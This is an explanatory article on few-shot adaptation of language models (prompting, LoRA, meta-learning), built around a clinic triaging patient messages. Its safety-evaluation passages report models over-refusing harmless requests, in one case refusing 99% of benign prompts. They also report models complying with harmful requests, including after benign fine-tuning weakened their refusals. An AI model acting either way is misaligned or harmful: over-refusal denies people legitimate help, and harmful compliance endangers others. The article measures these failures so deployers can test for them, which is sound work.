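# Adapting large pretrained models from a few examples: low-rank adapters, meta-learning and reliable deployment

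## The basic ideas of adapting a large model from few examples

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on very broad data so that others can later fit it to their own tasks. Few-shot adaptation means doing that fitting with between one and a few hundred examples. Organisations use it because they rarely have much data for their particular task. The main tools are low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Both can unintentionally change other behaviour, including the model's refusals of dangerous requests, so testing is as important to the subject as training.

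Suppose a clinic receives more messages through its online patient portal than staff can read in time, so it wants software to sort them. Each message needs one of four labels: self-care, routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Zhou and Li (2026) used these labels for a real version of this task in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*. The clinic's staff have labelled 50 old messages by hand. They could label some more, but they cannot easily get labelled messages from elsewhere. Portal messages are protected health information, which makes suitable collections of real ones hard to assemble, according to the survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026).

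### Weights, loss and a gradient step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that training can change. A small language model has around eight billion weights. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output was. For the clinic, the usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If a message describes an emergency and the model gave that label a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 100%.

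The gradient measures how steeply the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and α for the step size. For example, a weight of 0.80 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.78. Training repeats this step, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from pretrained weights.

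### Pretraining, alignment training and adaptation

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Most developers don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its Olmo models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and finally 50 or 100 billion to improve the model's handling of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant.

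Alignment training, which many papers call post-training, turns the base model into an aligned model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Developers typically train the model to imitate good answers, then train it on comparisons between answers, then on rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which copied the Olmo recipe without its reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million example answers for the imitation stage alone. Refusal examples make up a modest share of such data. About 260,000 comparisons were in the set for Olmo 3's Instruct model, and 26,706 of them concern safety, according to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). These safety comparisons teach the model to decline dangerous requests but answer safe questions that contain alarming words.

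Alignment training takes much less computation than pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites 3,640 units of computation for pretraining, 4.9 for imitation and 60 for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The gap has since narrowed. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of alignment training, including repeated alignment runs to find good settings.

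Adaptation is the last stage of training, and the deployer does it. At a hundred tokens a message, the clinic's 50 messages come to 5,000 tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the alignment training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, nine million times as much. Fifty messages are too few to teach a model medicine or English, so they can only direct the abilities it already has towards one job. A small dataset can still change the model a lot, because how far the weights move depends on the number and size of the training steps, and a deployer can take many steps on 50 messages.

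### How few is "few", and what the examples contain

Researchers use "shot" to count different things. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called a prompt with only an instruction "zero-shot", one with a single worked example "one-shot", and one with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, "few-shot". Zhou and Li follow that usage, so their 12-shot prompt holds twelve messages, three for each label. In meta-learning the number usually counts examples per label, so the same twelve messages would make a 3-shot task. In *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025) use "5-shot" to mean five gradient steps on five batches. Two "5-shot" results may therefore come from models that were given very different amounts of data.

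Changing a model's weights takes more examples. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises starting with 50 good ones. If those 50 make no difference, OpenAI recommends rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more.

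That advice applies to the most direct form of feedback, in which each message is paired with its correct label. Some tasks, such as drafting the clinic's replies to patients, have no single correct answer. A nurse may struggle to write the ideal reply but still see at once which of two drafts is better. This judgement is called a pairwise preference, and a training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the sample from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the prompt asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a forecast with temperatures, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. Both could be true. The pair shows that someone wanted the detail, but not whether a third answer would have been better still.

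A reward is a number that scores an answer the model itself produced. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* suggests several dozen to a few hundred prompts for a first attempt, and gives two conditions that matter for small tasks. The model must already succeed some of the time, because if it always fails, there are no high-scoring answers to reinforce. The task should also be hard to get right by guessing, which is a problem for the clinic because a random guess among its four labels gets the full reward one time in four.

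OpenAI is closing the service behind these guides. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. A clinic starting today needs another provider or a model whose weights it can download.

### Three ways to adapt

The clinic can put its labelled messages in the prompt, before the message it wants sorted, and the model will continue the pattern. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-3's accuracy on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% without examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen or so. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in pretraining. Examples don't always help with patient messages. Zhou and Li tested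 six smaller or older models and scored them by macro-F1. This score is an average over the four labels that counts both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The mean was 0.351 with no examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve, and four of the six models did worse with four examples than with none.

The clinic can instead train an adapter. It freezes the model, adds a small set of new weights, and takes gradient steps on those weights only. In LoRA, the new weights form two thin matrices whose product is added to a large frozen matrix. After training, the prompt no longer needs the examples because the adapter was trained on them, and the clinic can remove the adapter to get the original model back.

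Another option is to start from a model already prepared by meta-learning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduces MAML, which treats whole tasks as training examples and searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task give good results. For the clinic, the training tasks might be the sorting problems of other clinics. Meta-learning therefore still needs many examples, but most of them come from other tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 34 tasks with 68,000 examples in all to prepare a set of low-rank adapters, which they then tried on 15 new tasks. Their work shows that meta-learning and LoRA can be used together.

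### What a deployer has to find out

Whichever method the clinic chooses, it has to establish three things before relying on the adapted model: whether the model has learned the task, whether staff can trust it on new messages, and whether anything else about it has changed.

To find out whether the model has learned the task, the clinic must keep some labelled messages out of training. Meta-learning papers call the examples used for adaptation the support set and the held-out ones the query set. Every practice task in meta-learning has its own support and query sets, and training uses the errors on those query sets, so only the query set of a new task is a test. Suppose the clinic adapts the model on 40 messages and tests it on 10. Ten is so few that if the model sorts eight correctly, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 49% to 94%.

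Emergencies make this worse because they are rare. Zhou and Li oversampled messages with alarming keywords and still had only 26 emergencies among the 300 in their test set. At that rate, the clinic's ten examples would include about one. An average score can also hide the errors that matter most. With twelve examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached a macro-F1 of 0.464 and correctly labelled 11 of the 26 emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored barely higher, at 0.475, but correctly labelled 17. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest, at 0.404, but it gave an urgent or emergency label to 62 of the 63 messages that needed a clinician within two days, compared with 55 for each of the other models. A clinic most worried about missing emergencies might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini despite its lower average.

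A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so good results on those examples don't show that it will be reliable on new messages. This problem is called overfitting, and it happens when the loss on the support set keeps falling while performance on other messages stalls or gets worse. It is more likely with small datasets. A routine LoRA run might take 200 steps with eight examples each, which would show the model each of the clinic's 40 messages 40 times. The model may then learn coincidences in the sample. For example, if both emergencies in the support set happen to mention a weekend, it may treat "Saturday" as a sign of an emergency. Testing on the query set catches some of this, but that set comes from the same old messages, and next winter's messages may look different.

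Staff also need to know when to doubt an answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. Zhang and colleagues tested an unadapted Llama 3 8B on a set of classification tasks and found 26.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.458, meaning its stated probabilities were off by 46 percentage points on average. The clinic could not safely use such a model and send only the low-confidence messages to a nurse.

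The last thing to check is everything the clinic did not mean to change, and safety behaviour comes first. Researchers measure it as two rates: how often the model gives harmful requests the help they ask for (harmful compliance), and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). Neither predicts the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 models with downloadable weights and found a correlation of −0.03. Four of the models on one benchmark, OR-Bench, give an idea of the spread:

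| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses far more requests than the other models but is still unsafe. A low rate of harmful compliance can also be misleading if the model refuses almost everything. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defences that resist harmful requests about equally well. On 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they sound toxic, one defended model refused 66% and the other 99%, while the undefended model refused 53%.

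Measuring both rates requires classifying thousands of answers, usually with another language model, called the judge model. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used two judges to classify each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text. The two agreed on whether the answer complied in 98.7% of cases. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, the judges agreed well on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The requests probably explain much of the difference between the studies, since asking how to rob a bank is less ambiguous than a borderline remark about a social group.

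Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause such changes. Of the 138 models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on benign datasets, 84 became at least ten percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests. A provider's own checks cover only part of the problem. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories and blocks models that fail too often, but it also advises customers to run their own evaluations. Because all 13 categories are kinds of harmful content, a model that had started to refuse patients' ordinary questions about overdoses or self-harm could still pass every test.

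## Deciding between examples in the prompt and a change to the weights

The clinic can put its 50 labelled messages in the prompt or use them to train the model. Prompting is quicker to set up and easier to undo, and with few examples it often works as well as training. Training becomes more attractive as the clinic collects more examples and handles more messages.

### What happens when the examples are in the prompt

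To sort a new message, the clinic's software writes out each example message with its label, then the new message with a blank for its label. The model gives each of the four labels a probability, and the software picks the most probable one. The model doesn't retain the examples, so the software must supply them all again for the next message. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, estimated that k examples multiply the computation for each answer by about k + 1, so the clinic's 50 examples would multiply it by about 51.

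Caching avoids much of this repetition. A language model processes text from left to right, so its intermediate results for the examples don't depend on the message that follows. The software can therefore store those results and reuse them, but they take up a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 would need over 144 gigabytes for 32 examples of 512 tokens each.

A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, limits how many examples fit in the prompt. Meta's OPT models, which researchers still used in 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, too small for 32 examples of one standard task. Current windows hold far more, but extra examples don't always help. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply beyond about 900 examples, even in larger models. Other researchers have found gains from hundreds or thousands of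 examples on difficult datasets, so the useful maximum seems to depend on the model and the task.

The best number can also be very small. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models on 200 test items per setting. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
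| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Chance could explain the small differences for Gemini, but not the swings in the Llama models. The clinic therefore shouldn't assume that all 50 messages belong in the prompt. It should try different numbers of examples and compare the results on held-out messages.

The order and format of the examples matter too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reordering the examples strongly affected the answers, and others in which models still did well when the examples had wrong labels. Apparently a model can use examples to identify the kind of task and then rely on what it learned in pretraining. If a clinic has an unusual rule, such as sending every question about a certain new medicine to a clinician, the model may pick up the four labels from the examples but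 miss that rule, so the clinic should also state the rule in words.

### Comparisons of prompting and training

Liu and colleagues made the best-known early case for training. They started from T0, an 11-billion-weight model that its developers had already trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. For each new task, they used 20 to 70 examples to train a small set of vectors that rescale the model's internal signals. On tasks that were not in T0's original training, this method reached 72.4% accuracy, while GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, reached 66.6% with examples in its prompt. On RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 training examples each, their method scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for people.

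However, T0 scored 66.9% on the first set of tasks with no examples. Training on the examples added 5.5 points, and the rest of the result came from the choice of model. A fair test has to use the same model for prompting with the examples and for training on them.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared prompting with training on seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each model got 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data, and the researchers repeated the comparison with ten different draws of examples. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. The researchers also tested pairs designed to mislead a model that only looks for shared words. On these, with examples from the RTE dataset, training beat prompting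 by 12 percentage points in the 6.7-billion-weight model and 11 points in the 13-billion one, but was 2 points behind in the largest. Results for both methods varied widely with the draw of examples. In a further test, LoRA performed about as well as training all the weights.

Later studies have also disagreed. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute this to unequal conditions. Some studies that favoured training had compared different model sizes or different numbers of examples, while some that favoured prompting had stopped training after a single pass through the data. To avoid these problems, Ghosh and colleagues invented artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a grammar no model could have seen. They gave 18 open models the same strings, either in the prompt or as data for full fine-tuning, and tested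 whether each model assigned valid strings a higher probability than strings with one small error. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Every model scored above 0.99 when trained on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Most models did better with training than with prompting even with the same number of examples, and the gap grew as examples were added. But when the researchers changed the grammar between learning and testing, the two methods did about equally well, and both coped only with the smallest change. Prompting was also more sensitive to the symbols used, and did worst with tokens that the models had rarely seen in pretraining. A clinic that uses prompting should therefore probably label its categories "emergency care" and "self-care" rather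 than use internal codes.

These experiments cover models of up to 13 billion weights without instruction training, so they don't show what the largest current models would do. But they support the usual advice to start with prompting and move to training as data accumulate. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* reports an extreme case in which three examples in the prompt matched training on 5,000. With more data, the results from training kept improving while those from prompting got worse.

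### Learning a pattern and learning a fact

Prompting has a clearer advantage when the model has to reason from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or as training data. In one test, the facts were sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then described them, for instance as the director of a certain film. The model had to pick the right name for a description. It was almost always right when the sentences were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after training on them, because it preferred names that had appeared as answers during training.

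Prompting also did better than training when the answer required combining two facts. But when the model knew only one fact about a category, prompting helped very little, and in a smaller version of Gemini it did worse than training on some tests. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, found that a small Llama model answered 87.7% of questions correctly with a short passage of text in the prompt and 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage. They then trained the model so that one gradient step would imitate prompting.

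Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to get much of the benefit of prompting into the weights. They put the dataset in a prompt, asked a model to write out what followed from it, and added these inferences to the training data. Training on the expanded data often did better than prompting. The clinic could do this with its written triage rules if staff check the inferences first.

These findings don't contradict those of Ghosh and colleagues, because continuing a pattern is a different task from working out what a fact implies. The clinic's task is mostly to continue a pattern, since the model has to sort new messages the way staff sorted the old ones.

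Training may also teach a model less than the word "learning" suggests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, compared the internal states of 18 models before and after adaptation. LoRA shifted those states in nearly the same direction whatever the input. When the researchers replaced each adapter's output with its average, a constant, the models kept 85% of their improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. They kept 74% on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which they could learn only from the training data. Examples in the prompt changed the internal states in ways that depended more on the input.

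Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model usually has the ability already and that adaptation gets the model to use it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing the average part still left 61% of the improvement on the 17 tasks.

### Complex new material in the prompt

Putting a clinic's whole procedures manual in the prompt may not be enough for a model to apply it correctly. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use such material. Experts wrote 500 documents, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The documents contained knowledge that was absent from the models' pretraining data or very unlikely to be in it. Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

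A task counted as solved only if the answer met every one of its criteria, which averaged 16.6 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, so a model could score low and still get most of the material right. The errors are still worrying for anyone who relies on a long prompt. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document and 62% misapplied something, with many doing both. Success also fell as the input grew longer.

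Newer models may do better, but clever prompting doesn't seem to help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods did little better on this benchmark than putting the full material in the prompt. Dou and colleagues did not test training on the documents, so their results don't show that it would work better. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that training on the raw text alone could work worse.

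### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose each of the clinic's 50 examples takes 200 tokens, including the label, so that the examples add 10,000 tokens to the prompt for every message. Liu and colleagues use the common rule of thumb that a model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token and about 6N to train on one. Suppose also that the clinic would use the same model either way, and that training takes 200 steps with eight examples each.

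- Extra cost of prompting, per message: 10,000 × 2N = 20,000N
- One-off cost of training: 200 × 8 × 200 × 6N = 1,920,000N
- Break-even point: 1,920,000N ÷ 20,000N = 96 messages

The size of the model cancels out, and so does the length of the examples. The answer depends much more on caching and on how many training runs the clinic needs to find good settings. The table assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one.

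| Training runs | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 messages | 960 messages |
| 20 | 1,920 messages | 19,200 messages |

Liu and colleagues reported an even lower figure, with their training run using about as much compute as 20 answers from GPT-3. But that compares training a small model with prompting a much larger one. If T0 is used for both, without caching, their numbers give a break-even point of about 600 answers.

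For a small organisation, staff time will usually matter more than computation. Suppose that training and checking an adapter takes 20 more hours of work than prompting, at $100 an hour, and that the provider charges $1 per million prompt tokens. The examples add one cent to each message, so the clinic needs 200,000 messages to recover the $2,000. At 300 messages a day, that takes almost two years. Caching, or any extra charge for hosting the adapted model, would make it take longer. A company that handles a million messages a day would recover the money in a few hours.

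### Choosing between them

With a few dozen examples, the clinic should start with prompting. It should vary the number and order of the examples, test each version on held-out messages, and train only if the results aren't good enough or the running cost is too high. With several hundred examples, it's worth trying both prompting and training on the same test set. The clinic can also combine the two. Zhang and colleagues, who prepared adapters by meta-learning, got further gains by adding examples to the prompt.

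Prompting is the better choice if the rules change often or if the clinic may have to withdraw an example. Staff can delete a patient's message from the prompt in seconds. If the clinic has trained an adapter on that message, it can switch off the whole adapter, but removing one message's influence normally means retraining without it.

Safety is another reason to try prompting first. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as it did in most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained. Examples in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour, but the effect ends when staff remove them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that flawed examples changed some models' answers to unrelated questions, though several other models showed no such effect. The clinic should therefore check refusals whichever method it chooses and, if it uses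 prompting, run those checks with the examples in place.

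## Training a low-rank adapter

If prompting doesn't sort the messages well enough, the clinic can train an adapter with LoRA. This takes much less memory than full fine-tuning, and on small datasets it usually works about as well. The clinic has to choose several settings, and the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) matters most.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To process a token, the model repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. With LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, the adapted matrix is:

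W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is usually small, such as 16. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts.

The rank r limits how independently the rows of W can change. Suppose r is 1, B is the column (0.1, 0.2) and A is the row (3, −1). Then BA has the rows (0.3, −0.1) and (0.6, −0.2). The second row is twice the first, and no rank-1 adapter can change the two rows independently. A rank-16 adapter changes W by the sum of 16 such matrices.

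A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original number. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights and takes up roughly 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the first outputs are exactly those of the original model. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the gradients for the two thin matrices are:

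- for B: (α/r)GAᵀ
- for A: (α/r)BᵀG

Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at the first step, and only B changes. From the second step on, both matrices can change. If both started at zero, neither would ever change.

LoRA also saves computation. Full fine-tuning performs three multiplications per weight for each token: one to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA skips the last of these for the frozen weights. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. At that rate, the clinic's break-even point falls from 96 messages to about 65. LoRA may not save time in practice, however. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that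 it tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard software and equal batch sizes.

The memory saving is more dependable. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and several running averages for every weight, and according to Thinking Machines Lab it usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model.

### Merging, removing and serving adapters

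After training, the clinic can merge the adapter by computing W′ once and using it in place of W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. To undo the merge, the clinic can subtract the adapter or, more simply, reload the original model.

Merging works less well for a provider with many customers. *CaraServe* (2024) points out that a base model can merge with only one adapter at a time, so a provider with a hundred merged adapters needs a hundred copies of the model. The provider could instead keep one copy and swap adapters by subtracting one from the weights and adding the next, but according to *S-LoRA* (2023) this causes long delays when requests for different adapters arrive together.

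Serving systems avoid the problem by leaving the adapters unmerged. The output of an adapted layer is Wx + (α/r)BAx. The system computes Wx for all waiting requests in one batch, whichever adapter they need, and then adds the small adapter term (α/r)BAx for each request. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes this as the common design of recent systems. *LoRA Land* (2024) reports serving 25 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to thousands of users from a single chip, and *S-LoRA* describes a system designed for thousands of adapters on one machine.

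The clinic could therefore use one adapter to sort messages and another to draft replies, without paying for two models. But it has a reason to keep the ranks modest, because *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports severe slowdowns when adapters of different ranks share a server.

### Does LoRA learn as well as full fine-tuning?

How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends mainly on how much the model has to learn. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate for each method. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in a Python test and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%.

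LoRA did better when trained on a smaller set of about 110,000 programming questions with answers. Rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7% after four passes through the data. Rank 256 reached 49.8%, about the same as full fine-tuning's best result of 49.7%. In mathematics, rank 64 was already close to full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab then tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For each condition, the researchers tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. They trained on two large public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, and compared the loss at each step. High-rank LoRA followed nearly the same curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters also followed it at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The researchers suggest that a small adapter runs out of capacity for new information. That would also account for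 the poor results in continued pretraining, which involves far more data.

Others have repeated parts of this work. Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes. With 1,000 examples, all ranks from 1 to 64 performed about as well as full fine-tuning. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 performed worse than full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above still performed about as well. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in training from rewards, where each answer gives the model very little information to learn from.

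Baseten researchers O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran the largest retest. Their paper, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models and four customer datasets of 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, so the methods aren't quite equivalent, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In a related experiment where a judge model scored the answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

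LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning in one recent comparison on a task like the clinic's, but the choice of learning rates may explain the entire gap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tested both methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using a model built to read text rather than write it. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% over 15 runs each. The researchers had fixed the learning rates in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. On validation data, this lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

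Most of these datasets are much larger than the clinic's. The closest evidence is still the test by Mosbach and colleagues, in which LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning with 16 examples. The clinic has little to gain from full fine-tuning unless it collects far more data.

### Changes to the weights and forgetting

Two models can score equally on a new task but differ in how much they have forgotten. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on these tests and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%, but the LoRA model had learned less about programming. After training on mathematics, the rank-256 LoRA model had forgotten almost as much as the fully fine-tuned one.

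In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the input, produces one direction in the output, and has a singular value that measures its strength. They compared the directions of the ten strongest parts of each fine-tuned matrix with all those in the original matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

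In the fully fine-tuned models, almost every strong direction closely matched an original one. The LoRA models also had strong directions that resembled none of the originals, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. A blend of all 4,096 original directions can resemble none of them, since an even blend has a similarity of only 1/64 with each. Intruder dimensions appeared in Llama 2 models at ranks up to 256, but not in a mathematics model at rank 2,048. They appeared even when LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on the new task.

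To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened only the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength cut forgetting, measured as loss on pretraining text, by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting and that keeping them at full strength adds little to task accuracy.

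LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these experiments. It forgot more when the learning rate was high, though its accuracy on the new task stayed about the same. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next, each task added more intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. When the clinic has new messages to add, it should therefore train a fresh adapter on the original model, using the old and new messages together.

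To explain the difference between the methods, Xie and Alanwar (2026) propose in *The Intruder Threshold* that an intruder dimension appears when the update to a layer passes a threshold that depends on the original weights. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over many directions and stays far below the threshold, while LoRA concentrates its update in a few. By limiting the update in each layer, Xie and Alanwar reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model they tested, without lowering performance on the task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that penalizing changes to important weights recovered about four percentage points of lost performance.

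LoRA may not protect other abilities. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models could still follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model followed 78% of them. Scores fell with more training, by similar amounts for LoRA and full fine-tuning. "LoRA forgets less" is a fair summary for common sense and pretraining text at moderate learning rates, but the clinic can't rely on it for instruction-following. None of these tests covers refusals.

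### Choosing the settings

**Layers.** A typical language model has two main kinds of weight matrix. Attention matrices combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward matrices process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The inventors of LoRA adapted only attention matrices, and many users did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works less well than adapting only the feed-forward matrices, even with a similar number of adapter weights (250 million for attention and 240 million for feed-forward). Adapting both kinds did about as well as adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. The simplest choice is to adapt all the matrices.

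**Rank.** Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that an adapter learning from example answers should have at least as many weights as the answers have tokens. The clinic's 50 labels total perhaps 150 tokens, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has over two million weights. With 5,000 longer examples, O'Neill and colleagues found that raising the rank brought small gains up to 64 and almost none beyond it. The clinic's adapter will have enough capacity at any ordinary rank, but rank may still matter if some labels are wrong.

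Some researchers keep the scaling constant α at 32 for every rank, and others set it to twice the rank. The choice affects which learning rate works best. BA is a sum of r rank-1 terms, and at the first step each term has the same expected size. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so with a fixed α the size of the first update doesn't depend on the rank. Thinking Machines Lab found that, with α fixed, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

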